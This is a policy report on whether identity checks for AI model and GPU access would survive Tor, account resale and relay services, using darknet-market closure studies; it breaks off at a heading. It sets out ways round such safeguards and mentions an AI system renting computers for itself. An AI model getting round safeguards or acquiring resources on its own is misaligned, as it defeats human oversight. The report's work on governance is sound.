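# Would Know-Your-Customer Rules for AI Inference Providers Survive Anonymity Networks?

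## What would identity checks on AI access involve, and what do anonymity networks hide?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a company to verify a customer's identity before serving them, and usually to monitor the account afterwards. Banks have followed such rules for decades, mainly to make money laundering harder. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government extend them to companies that supply the computing power behind advanced AI. A related proposal would cover inference providers, the companies that run a trained AI model and sell its answers. They usually do this through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model, using a secret key that identifies the account. A provider that knows its customers could, in principle, refuse the few who want help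 with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

It is not obvious whether identity checks on AI access would work. Tor, the best-known anonymity network, hides which network address is connecting to which service, and people have used it to buy drugs online for well over a decade. Tor cannot supply a passport, so it cannot by itself get someone past an identity check. But a person without a suitable passport can look for an account that somebody else opened with theirs. The checks' effectiveness then depends mostly on the market for such accounts, including who sells them, how long they last, and whether people bother to buy them.

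### The four parts of a KYC check

American banks' know-your-customer rules come from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four duties: identify and verify customers, do the same for the people who own or control a corporate customer, understand the purpose of the relationship, and keep monitoring it. The international standard, in CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, is almost the same. For AI, it is more useful to divide the process slightly differently, into collecting an identity, verifying it, judging the customer's risk and monitoring the account, because each step catches different people.

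Collecting identities is the cheapest part of an identity check and the least effective. When a company opens a US bank account, FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) require a name, date of birth, address and government identification number for everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, and for one person who runs it. A firm with five equal owners therefore has to name a manager but none of its owners. The rule forbids "straw men", people who stand in for the real owner, but the customer supplies the names, and the bank may rely on them unless it has reason to doubt them. An AI company that copied this rule would learn only the names its customers chose to give. That would still deter anyone who wants no name on file, let the company check applicants against its own list of banned customers, and give investigators a place to start.

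Verification tests whether the name is true. *Identity Proofing Overview*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes checking that a document is genuine from checking that it belongs to the person presenting it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check of this kind at a model developer. The user shows a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital licences. Its rule on photocopies is stricter than the one for US banks, which may accept them when verifying a company's owner.

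Such a check should stop an impostor who makes little effort. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* describes a few broad ways around it: forged documents, invented people, stolen identities, faked video, and real people whom a fraudster tricks into completing the check, for instance by posing as an employer. A person can also pass honestly, with their own face and passport, and later sell the account. A better identity check would not catch this, because nothing was false when the person took it.

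Judging risk means asking what the customer wants the service for and whether the answer fits. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, contrasts a genuine security firm that looks for holes in a bank's software in order to fix them with an unknown entity in North Korea that asks for the same help. Providers can also use risk to decide who has to show a document. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a policy that took effect in July lets Anthropic request ID from a small subset of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned. This spares nearly everybody the trouble, but under a policy like this one, users whose accounts are never flagged are not asked for ID.

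Of the four, only monitoring continues after the account opens, so only monitoring might catch an account that has changed hands. A provider can look for a sudden change in the number or subject of an account's requests. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a restrained form, in which an automated system inspects traffic and retains logs only when a precise classifier flags a particular kind of misuse, such as pathogen development. The paper also records the standing objection that KYC for cloud companies conflicts with privacy law. The objection is stronger for AI than for bank transfers, because people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and a verified account links those conversations to a legal name.

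### One request, and the places where someone could ask for a name

In the simplest case, a customer signs up with a model developer, receives a key and sends a question. The developer runs the model itself, so it holds the account, the payment record, the network address and the text of the question, and it can carry out all four parts of KYC on its own.

Many business customers buy a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Google's instead of directly from its developer, so the cloud company has the contract and billing details. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the commitments in the large vendors' own documents as of May 2026. All of the vendors tie requests to an authenticated account, which the paper distinguishes from full regulatory KYC. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though some customers can opt for no retention. Google's standard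 period is 90 days.

A third kind of seller stands between the customer and whoever runs the model, which makes the user harder to identify. The lawful version is ordinary corporate infrastructure. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway at a financial-services company. Employees present an internal credential, and the gateway fetches the AI vendor's key, charges the use to the right person and never shows them the key. The company knows who asked what, but the vendor knows only that a financial-services company asked. Users can still be identified through the company, which has good reason to keep accurate records.

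Vendors' terms forbid customers to resell their keys, yet *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) documents a commercial shadow market that sells discounted access to leading models without the vendors' geographic limits. These resellers can work much like other intermediaries, holding the key and passing on customers' questions, but they gain nothing by telling the vendor who those customers are. They often run servers, known in the trade as relays, that pool many customers behind a few accounts. Much of the demand looks harmless. *Real Money, Fake Models* traces it to researchers in countries that the vendors do not serve and to students who cannot afford business prices. This is a problem for a KYC rule because people who misuse the models can hide among these customers.

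The last point at which identity can be checked is the company that rents out GPUs by the hour. A customer can load an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and run it on rented GPUs without an inference provider. The rental company bills the customer but doesn't need to see any of the prompts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Egan and Heim for such companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total nears a regulatory threshold, without inspecting data or code. The paper concedes that a refused customer can split the work among several providers or countries. A more basic problem is that counting chip-hours suits the enormous, months-long job of training a frontier model, while someone running a downloaded model on a few rented chips would hardly move the total toward the threshold.

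Ansari points out that KYC for training deals with a few large customers who commit to long jobs, while KYC for inference must handle huge numbers of small requests, most of them from software. Ansari also tested each control against twelve combinations of attacker skill and attacker role. Account identity with request tracing was adequate in two, partly adequate in two, inadequate in two, and irrelevant in the other six. Across all the controls, ratings were good only where the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill.

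### How Tor works

Tor is free software and a network of several thousand servers that volunteers run. Its documentation uses both "relay" and "node" for these servers. This report uses "node" to avoid confusion with resellers' relays, which are different.

The Tor Project's *A short introduction to Tor* describes how Tor connects a user to a website. The user's software downloads a signed list of nodes and chooses a path through them, typically three nodes long. It builds the path, agreeing on a separate encryption key with each node, and then wraps each message in one layer of encryption per node. The first node removes a layer and finds only an instruction to pass the rest to the second, which does the same and passes the message to the third. The third, called the exit node, removes the last layer and contacts the website.

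This routing is meant to keep any single node's operator from linking a user to the site they visit. The first node's operator can see the user's network address but not which site they want. The middle node's operator can see only the two neighbouring nodes. The exit node's operator can see the site but not the user, who appears to the site to be connecting from the exit node. As ARTICLE 19 (2021), a free-expression group, points out, the exit node's operator can also read any message that lacks its own encryption. Requests to an AI company normally have that encryption, so the operator would learn that somebody is using the company's service but could not read the question.

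Tor has limits that its designers stated at the outset. The 2004 design paper, *Tor* by Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, states that the system does not claim to defeat an observer who watches both ends of the path. Such an observer can match the timing and volume of traffic going in with the traffic coming out, and Mathewson and Murdoch wrote in *Top changes in Tor since the 2004 design paper (Part 2)* that no reasonably efficient proposal removes the danger. The 2004 design also did not try to hide that a person was using Tor. The Tor Project explains that users can now make this harder to spot by entering through unlisted nodes called bridges and by running add-ons that disguise the traffic. Any website can still block Tor users because the list of exit nodes is public. The Tor Project's *Why Tor's relay list is public and cannot be hidden* defends this on the principle that people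 have the right to decide from whom they accept connections.

So far only the visitor is hidden. An onion service hides the website as well, and darknet markets depend on this. The Tor Project explains it with a newspaper that wants anonymous tips:

1. The newspaper's server connects, through Tor, to a few nodes that agree to act as introduction points. They do not learn where the server is.
2. The server signs a notice that lists those points and uploads it to a directory spread across the network. Its web address is itself a public key, so a visitor can check that the notice is genuine.
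3. The visitor picks another node as a meeting place and sends word of it, with a one-time secret, through an introduction point.
4. The server connects to the meeting place through its own path. The two now talk across six nodes, three of each side's choosing, and neither learns the other's network address.

### An account is not an address

Know-Your-Customer (KYC) checks link an account to a person, while Tor hides where a connection comes from. The 2004 Tor paper already noted that users could be "anonymous to the network yet authenticated to the responder". Someone who logs in to a verified AI account over Tor hides their location, but the company still knows whose account it is. Tor also doesn't help a user get around the check if the company asks for a passport and a live selfie.

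Tor does remove supporting evidence. The company can no longer tell which country a request comes from or notice that forty accounts all connect from one flat, and the police have one less lead if they investigate later. A cautious company can block Tor exit nodes or run an extra check on users who connect through them, though either measure inconveniences journalists and others with honest reasons to use Tor.

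The larger threat is indirect, because Tor can keep marketplaces for verified accounts running. On an onion service, people can sell accounts that have passed identity checks, either their own or stolen, to buyers who could not pass. Those buyers may never use Tor to query the model.

VPNs, residential proxies and cryptocurrency are often grouped with Tor. A VPN, or virtual private network, passes traffic through one company's servers. The website sees the VPN's address, but the VPN company can know both ends of the connection, so the user has to trust it. Dingledine and colleagues saw this weakness in all single-server designs. A residential proxy sends traffic through somebody's home internet connection, so that it looks like an ordinary household's. There is no public list of these proxies to block, so they are probably harder for an AI company's location checks to catch than Tor is. Cryptocurrency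 doesn't hide a network address, but it lets a buyer pay without a bank card in their name. Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, though, and investigators can follow the money to wherever somebody changes it into ordinary currency. Neither Tor nor any of these tools gets a person through a competent document-and-face check.

### Deterrence, displacement, chokepoints

Suppose parents keep parking on the pavement outside a school, and the council sends a traffic warden. Some parents decide that the drive is no longer worth it and walk. This is deterrence, a fall in an activity because people judge it too much trouble or too risky. Others park on the pavement round the corner. This is displacement, the move of an unwanted activity to another place, method or supplier when the first is blocked. The pavement outside the school is clear in both cases. Similarly, a count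 of the accounts that an AI company has banned cannot by itself show whether misuse fell or moved.

A chokepoint is a service that an illicit trade depends on and for which it has few substitutes. If poachers on an island have to ship every carcass on the only ferry, the police can watch the ferry instead of patrolling the woods. Watching it achieves much less if half the islanders own dinghies. A good part of the argument over KYC for AI is about how many substitutes there are for the providers that would check identities.

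### How far the darknet comparison goes

A darknet market is an online marketplace for mostly illegal goods, reached through an anonymity network. Researchers have years of data on what happened when police closed such markets, but no comparable data on AI access. How well the darknet data applies to AI access depends on how similar the two trades are.

The two trades are quite alike for buyers. Customers use pseudonyms, deal with intermediaries rather than the original producer, and can hardly sue when cheated, so they have to rely on a seller's reputation instead of a contract. Cheating is a problem in AI resale too. *Real Money, Fake Models* is about services that make deceptive claims about which model they offer. Events that destroy buyers' trust in one trade could plausibly destroy it in the other.

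On the supply side, resold AI access mostly differs from the drug trade. Drug producers are criminals with no wish to help the police, and nobody can recall a parcel once it has left the warehouse. Resold AI access comes from a lawful company, and each question goes to that company's machines or a cloud partner's, where somebody can log it, slow it down or refuse it. Ansari found commercial forms of access control and rate limits at all three of the vendors examined most closely, and a means of suspending a running deployment at two. The reseller is therefore selling access that the supplier can cut off once it notices the resale.

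That advantage is real but limited. The supplier sees the questions sent through a reseller but not who asked them, and has to recognise misuse in traffic that comes mostly from students and programmers. Drug buyers come back every few weeks, whereas someone who wants one piece of malicious code may need an account for a single afternoon, so closing it the next morning does little good. AI access also requires no delivery address, unlike drugs bought by post. And the supplier can cut people off only from models it hosts, so no company can stop a customer from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded, and getting one does not require a black market.

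## Which identity checks already exist for AI models and rented GPUs?

As of December 2026, the United States has no general rule in force that requires companies to identify the people who rent their GPUs or pay to use their models. The Commerce Department drafted one for cloud companies in 2024 but seems to have left it unfinished. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department write another. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily started checking some customers' identities.

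### The 2023 proposal for compute providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* contains many of the ideas in the later rules. Egan and Heim wanted the duty to identify customers to begin at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so in 2023 the scheme would have covered only a handful of projects, all run by organisations that could afford to comply.

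A company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle would set its chip-hour warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the company would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the birth date, nationality, home address and ID number of everyone a bank would have to identify as an owner or controller. It would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

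Providers would report to the government only those customers who matched an official "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggested that the profile might include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, having directors with posts at research institutes in a country of concern, having funding of unclear origin, or requesting far more computing than the leading models of the day needed. They added in a footnote that the checks should confirm that a customer is a legal entity, in case an AI system tried to rent computers for itself.

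Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme. They accepted that smaller models could already raise concerns about chemical weapons or hacking, but thought that a threshold low enough to cover every model would produce too much information to be useful. They also raised the possibility of a two-tier version, with light checks on all cloud customers and full checks on the largest. The lower tier is close to what the Commerce Department later drafted.

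### The cloud rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

The U.S. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) sets no minimum size for its identity checks, so even a free trial account would count. It applies only to foreign customers and foreign owners, but a provider would have to establish who is foreign and could not simply take a customer's word for being American, so in practice everybody would face some sort of check.

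A foreign customer would then give the provider a name, address, payment source, email address and phone number, along with the locations where they planned to use the service. The provider would verify the customer's identity, through documents or another method, before opening the account. It would also log the IP addresses the customer connected from, and keep all these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last active.

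The provisions on resellers are the most relevant to AI access. A foreign company that resold American cloud services would have to run an identification programme to the same standard as its American supplier, and the supplier would be responsible for it. If Commerce asked for the reseller's written programme, the supplier would have ten days to provide it. If the supplier knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. An American reseller would itself count as a provider.

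Providers would also have 15 days to report any deal they knew could let a foreign person train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would cover the estimated amount of computation, the start and end dates, and how the customer planned to protect the finished model. Fines could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to 20 years.

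Commerce was prepared to accept monitoring in place of identity checks if the provider did it well. A provider could ask for an exemption from the checks, though not from the training reports, if it had a good enough programme for detecting abuse, including suspicious documents and odd account activity. Commerce would also consider whether the provider shared data with its competitors and helped the police.

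These requirements probably would not have applied to inference providers. The draft covers services on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined", which includes renting a GPU and loading an open-weight model onto it. On a plain reading, it does not cover sending questions to a developer's API, because the customer runs no software of their own on the developer's machines.

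The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, as the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) had announced. That day, Allison and Triolo (2024) wrote in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that they expected final rules before the end of the year, but none seem to have followed. President Trump revoked the order behind the AI-training reports in January 2025, but the identity checks rest on an earlier order, which he signed in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of Commerce that runs export controls, lists that earlier order among its authorities. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of the department's agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the cloud rule as either pending or withdrawn. The rule could be dormant rather than abandoned, but the summary is weak evidence because it covers only rules that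 affect international trade.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has approached the problem through export controls. American law restricts the sale of the best AI chips to China but has mostly let Chinese companies rent them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. This was legal, and would have been legal even if the data centre had been in the United States.

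The U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill to change this, the *Remote Access Security Act*, on 12 January 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill. The bill would let the Commerce Department control "remote access" as it controls exports. The term covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, where the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

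The bill itself does not require anyone to identify customers. Tan explains that if the Bureau of Industry and Security used its new power to write regulations, cloud companies would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence. Tan is cautious about how well this would work, since customers could use VPNs, split up large jobs, or hide their owners behind shell companies. The bureau already struggles to police shipments of physical chips, so most of the vetting would fall to the cloud companies.

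Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the Senate version, *S. 3519*, in December 2025. The think tank IAPS objects in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this text covers companies when they rent bare machines to train a model, but not when they train on a managed platform, where the cloud provider handles more of the software. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the House bill more broadly. Its *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* gives software sold as a service as an example of what Commerce could regulate. On that reading, the power might extend to some sellers of finished AI services, which the 2024 draft probably could not reach.

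The House bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, according to another bill tracker, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. Commerce may act without waiting for the bill. At the end of August, Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the department was drafting controls on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in countries such as Thailand and Singapore. That account is second-hand, but Tan notes that the bureau can already attach conditions to export licences for chips that go to foreign data centres.

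Commerce has used that route once, in a rule on chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and lets exporters seek case-by-case approval to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, where previously they could expect a refusal. In return, the exporter must certify that the buyer will run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The receiving data centre must limit the training and inference it offers its customers.

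A data centre in Shanghai that obtains H200s under this rule has to vet the people who log in to them, while a company renting out the same chips in Ohio has no equivalent general duty. The Ohio company may not deal with anybody on a US sanctions list, and it has some reason to look into its foreign customers. Baker McKenzie describes 2025 guidance in which the bureau warned that giving access to advanced chips for AI training could require a licence if the access might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries. That warning covers particular end uses and does not require companies to check every customer's identity.

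Members of Congress have also proposed three broader laws on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but none has been enacted. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes their common core as a new regulator in the Commerce Department, evaluations of models and a power to block dangerous ones. These are controls on developers and their products, and a regulator could use all of them without identifying any customers.

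### What Anthropic checks

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking for an identity document and a selfie in what it calls "a few use cases". It may ask when somebody tries to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal.

Anthropic changed its privacy policy with effect from 8 July. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reported that the change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to Team, Enterprise or API customers. That fits Anthropic's consumer terms, which place API keys under a separate commercial agreement.

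Anthropic may ask both consumers and organisations to verify their identity in some circumstances. An earlier version of its help page on verification covered only individuals. The current version adds organisations, which have to give a legal name, an address and a business registration number, while the person acting for them shows a photo ID. The page does not tie either kind of check to a particular plan, and Anthropic does not say it will verify every API customer.

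The July change came soon after a dispute with the government that, on its face, had little to do with KYC. On 12 June, according to it-daily's *New Anthropic Policy* (2026), a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The order targeted foreign users, but Techzine explains that Anthropic had no immediate way to identify them, so it withdrew the models from everybody. Techzine's suggestion that Anthropic wanted ID checks so it could restore the models is a guess, though a sensible one. A company cannot easily obey a ban on some users without a way to recognise them, so the government can push it towards identity checks without passing a KYC law.

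Anthropic's rules that took effect on 12 November depend on where a customer lives and who controls the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), people and businesses in unsupported regions, which include China, may not use Claude, and neither may companies elsewhere that are controlled from those regions. Access from such a region can trigger an identity check, and so can unauthorised resale. The Decoder had reported an earlier version of the ownership test that barred any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an unsupported region, including companies that reached Claude through a cloud service.

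A photo ID is poorly suited to enforcing either test. A passport shows nationality, but the rule concerns residence, and it treats a Chinese citizen living in Toronto differently from one living in Chengdu. EconoTimes quotes one user who passed a review with a Chinese passport and later lost access, and another who passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others with Chinese passports kept their access. These are users' own accounts, and Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures, so nobody outside the company can say how often its decisions are right. Ownership is even harder to check, because Anthropic does not ask organisations for a list of owners, although a registration number would let it look some of them up.

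### OpenAI's checks, and vetted access for security work

OpenAI started with its API, introducing organisation verification in April 2025. One person shows a government ID on behalf of an organisation to unlock some of the most advanced models. At launch, each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit slows down a single person collecting verified accounts, but it doesn't stop a reseller who can pay fifty people to show their IDs once each.

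Both companies also run vetted-access programmes for cybersecurity. Defenders and attackers can send the same request, and a model that refuses both is of little use to defenders. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals can verify themselves, and companies can apply on behalf of a team. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program opened in April 2026 and takes applications from professionals who do work such as penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission).

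These programmes place the burden of identification better than a general ID check does, because ordinary users don't have to identify themselves and the people who do have something to gain from it. But the programmes' value depends on the safeguards around the ordinary model. If an unvetted user can get the same help by rephrasing the question, the vetting mostly inconveniences honest professionals.

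The table compares the measures.

| Measure and status | Whose identity | Trigger | What the company verifies | Must resellers check their own customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme (proposed 2023) | Customers training the largest models, and their owners | Approaching a computing threshold | Incorporation, directors, owners | Not expressly; the provider asks about subletting |
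| Commerce's cloud rule (proposed 2024, never final) | Foreign customers and owners | Opening a cloud infrastructure account | Identity, using details such as address and payment source | Yes, if they sell American services |
| Remote Access Security Act (passed the House) | Nobody, until Commerce writes rules | Left to Commerce | Left to Commerce | Left to Commerce |
| Chip-export rule (in force since January 2026) | Remote users of certain chips sold to China | An exporter's licence application | Whether the user is a barred party | The chip buyer must vet its remote users |
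| Anthropic's identity checks (voluntary) | Some individuals and organisations | Certain capabilities, location, suspected resale, other safety reasons | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie; registration details for organisations | No; its terms forbid reselling keys |
| OpenAI's organisation verification (voluntary) | One person per organisation | Wanting certain advanced models | Government ID | No; its terms forbid reselling keys |
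| Vetted cybersecurity access (voluntary) | Security professionals and teams | Wanting help that safeguards would block | Identity and professional purpose | No; the terms on resale still apply |

### A verified account can have thousands of users

Suppose a six-person firm sells a homework app that runs on an AI developer's API. One director verifies her identity with a passport, and the firm puts its API key on its server. Four thousand teenagers then use the app. The key authenticates each of their requests as coming from a verified organisation, but the developer has checked only the director's identity and none of the teenagers'.

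This is legitimate, and most software that uses AI works in much the same way. But it means that "all our API customers are verified" would not tell us whether the people using the app had been verified. To verify them, the firm would have to identify the teenagers, which none of the voluntary schemes requires. The 2024 draft would not have required it either. It defines a customer as whoever contracts for the infrastructure account, and its reseller provisions apply to companies that resell the infrastructure itself, not to apps built on it.

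A bank-style rule can require authorised resellers to keep records, with penalties for those that don't. A company that bans resale can't impose the same duty on relay operators, because it officially has no resellers. When Anthropic detects a relay and demands identification, whoever opened the account has to produce a passport, while the relay's customers stay anonymous.

The government measures also apply almost entirely to foreign customers. The 2024 draft stops covering an account once the provider has established that the customer and all the owners are American, and the Remote Access Security Act covers only foreign persons. Both were written with foreign hackers or Chinese AI companies in mind. An American who rents a GPU with his own credit card to get help writing ransomware would have nothing further to prove under either.

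## Did drug trade fall when police closed darknet markets?

Drug sales on darknet markets fell after some police closures and then recovered, usually within weeks or a few months. The trade is now far larger than it was when the FBI closed the first big market in 2013.

Darknet market closures are better evidence of how quickly people replace a lost illicit supplier than of how they would respond to a lasting barrier such as KYC. A raid removes one market and leaves its rivals as easy to join as before, whereas a KYC rule that every provider obeyed would make all providers harder to join for as long as it lasted. The closest AI equivalent of a raid is a developer's ban on a large relay, which leaves the relay's customers free to look for another.

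### Silk Road and its replacement

Silk Road opened in 2011 and sold mainly drugs. In October 2013 the FBI shut it down, arrested its founder and seized more than $33 million in bitcoins. Its sellers and customers already had other markets they could use. In the next six weeks the number of sellers doubled on one rival market and more than quadrupled on another, according to earlier research that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) review in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* They warn that such counts do not prove much about displacement, because a surviving market can grow while the trade as a whole shrinks.

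Ladegaard (2019), in *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, followed individual sellers to find out whether they kept selling after police closed Silk Road. Silk Road 2 opened a month later. Its buyers had to leave feedback on each purchase, so Ladegaard estimated sellers' revenue by multiplying the number of reviews by the price. Almost a year after the raid, at least 84 sellers from the first Silk Road were still earning money on the second. They made up about 15 percent of its sellers, and their sales over that year came to $6.14 million.

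By then Silk Road 2 was taking in about $6.56 million a month. Earlier researchers had estimated the original Silk Road's monthly sales at $1.22 million in 2012 and $7.48 million in 2013, so within a year a single replacement had nearly matched the original's peak. The figure of 84 is a minimum because it leaves out sellers who changed their names and those who closed their accounts before Ladegaard began collecting data in October 2014. Because the data start so late, they also cannot show how far trade dropped in the first weeks after the raid.

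### Operation Onymous

In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed Silk Road 2 and several other markets in Operation Onymous. They arrested 17 people. Europol said the operation closed more than 50 markets, but Ladegaard used archived copies of a public directory and found that the number of available markets fell from 19 to 12. The number had risen to 22 by mid-May 2015.

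The number of markets is a poor measure of how much they sell, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni looked at sales, sellers and prices on five of the largest markets, three of which the police had closed. They used copies of the sites that an independent researcher, Gwern Branwen, had saved between January 2014 and March 2015. Branwen captured some weeks several times and others not at all, and nobody knows how much of each site is missing. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni judged the data too poor for formal before-and-after tests and relied on the broad trends.

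Sales, again estimated from customer reviews, declined for about nine weeks. Some of the decline came from the loss of three markets, but sales also dipped on Agora and Evolution, the two markets in the study that the police had left alone. This is some evidence that the operation deterred people who could have kept trading there. The effect wore off quickly, as sales picked up in the first week of January and were soon about twice as high as before the operation.

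Whether sellers were active after the closures depended on where they had traded before. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6 percent were selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks later, and 8 percent after twelve weeks. Of those who had sold only on those two markets, which stayed open, 75 percent were still active after four weeks and 81 percent after twelve. Sellers who had already traded on both closed and open markets were the most likely to be active, at 86 percent after four weeks and 89 percent after twelve. Some of the sellers who left would have done so anyway, because most seller accounts are short-lived.

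Ladegaard's results look very different. Of 672 sellers active on Silk Road 2 just before it closed, 357 later sold on Agora and 298 on Evolution, and an unknown number sold on both. They earned $27.88 million on Agora by the following August and $11.99 million on Evolution before it closed in March. Ladegaard suggests that the two papers' results may differ because they cover different markets, or because Branwen collected data irregularly while Ladegaard downloaded the sites daily.

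A simpler explanation is probably that the two papers count different sellers. The 6 to 8 percent covers only sellers who had no presence on a surviving market, while Ladegaard's count seems to include everyone from Silk Road 2, including those who already had accounts elsewhere. Both papers can then be right. Sellers with a second outlet lost little, while most of those who had relied on the closed markets disappeared, at least under their old names. A relay that already holds accounts with several AI developers would be in the same position as the sellers with a second outlet.

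The most surprising finding about Onymous is that the average weekly change in prices stayed below 2 percent after the operation. In an influential 1986 model by the economists Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, police pressure acts like a tax. Dealers charge more to compensate for the risk of prison, and users buy less. By this reasoning, Onymous should have raised prices, particularly as so many sellers left. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni compared each listing's price with its price a week earlier, so that they wouldn't mistake a change in what was on sale for a price rise.

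Prices may have stayed stable partly because the number of listings on Agora and Evolution held steady, so a seller who raised prices risked losing customers to competitors. The sellers who stayed may also have been those who worried least about arrest. Or they may have kept the advertised price but shipped smaller or weaker doses, which the data would not show. AI resellers can do much the same by misdescribing their models, so stable prices in that market would not prove that a crackdown had left buyers unaffected.

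### One seller's arrest

A month after Onymous, Dutch police arrested a man who sold under the name HollandOnline. He had been making about $11,800 a week from MDMA on Agora. The police kept the arrest secret until March 2015, so it could not have frightened other sellers. This makes it a fairly clean test of how much business competitors gain when a supplier disappears.

Ladegaard compared the weekly sales of 18 other Dutch MDMA sellers before and after the arrest, leaving out Christmas. Together they gained about $7,000 a week, or roughly 59 percent of what HollandOnline had been earning. The remaining 41 percent looks like a real reduction, but in Ladegaard's statistical model of all Dutch MDMA sales on Agora, the estimated fall after the arrest is only about 2 percent. The standard error is about 10, so the true effect could easily have been zero.

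### Twenty-four closures in the Bitcoin records

Onymous was one operation, and its effects may have been unusual. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) studied 24 closures using payments instead of web pages. Bitcoin's public ledger lists addresses, not names, and one person can have many addresses. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, grouped the addresses into probable users and identified those belonging to 31 markets. The resulting data covered 133 million transactions between June 2011 and July 2019.

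Only nine of the 24 closures resulted from police raids. Twelve were exit scams, in which the operators vanish with their customers' money, and three were voluntary closures. The study is therefore mainly about what happens when a market closes, whatever the cause.

After each closure, total trade across the markets fell and then recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. The team measured recovery with an indicator that stock traders use to spot a change of direction. It subtracts a 26-week moving average of trading volume from a 12-week one and compares the difference with its own recent average. An earlier draft, *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), treats an upward turn in this indicator as a sign of recovery. But an upward turn shows only that the decline has ended, so volume might still be well below its old level.

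The markets also varied enormously in size. The draft lists less than $2,000 in lifetime recorded trade for House of Lions, a market that police raided, and more than $1.1 billion for AlphaBay, which they also closed. Losing a market as small as House of Lions would not noticeably change total trade. A median that gives each closure equal weight will therefore understate the disruption caused by raids on large markets, which police would most like to repeat.

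ElBahrawy and colleagues used the same data to track where people went. They counted someone as a migrant if that person had used the closed market and began trading on another existing one after the closure. They did not count people who already used both as migrants to the second market, even if those people moved all their business there. On average, a single market took in about 66 percent of the migrants in the first week. Excluding a large Russian-language market, which most users of the English-language ones avoided, the most popular destination was the largest remaining market in 41 percent of cases. Within about six days, the top destination's share of all trade had more than doubled, to 27 percent.

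Users who moved to another market after a closure had traded much more than those who did not. Their median spending and receipts combined were $3,883 across the whole dataset, compared with $387 for the others. On the closed market alone, the medians were $263 and $74. The users who dropped out had accounted for little of the trade, which helps explain how it could recover without them.

The number of people who dropped out is harder to measure. About 38 percent of all users made only one transaction, so many would have left even without a closure. To allow for this, ElBahrawy and colleagues tracked "returning users", people active on a given day who had also been active in the week before. Five days after a closure, the number of returning users was typically 85 percent of its level on the closing day. They conclude that the vast majority of returning users moved to another market. However,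 the measure seems to include users whose own market was still open, so losses among the closed market's customers could be much higher than 15 percent. Five days is also too soon to distinguish people who have given up from those waiting to see which market looks safe.

### Opioids in 2019

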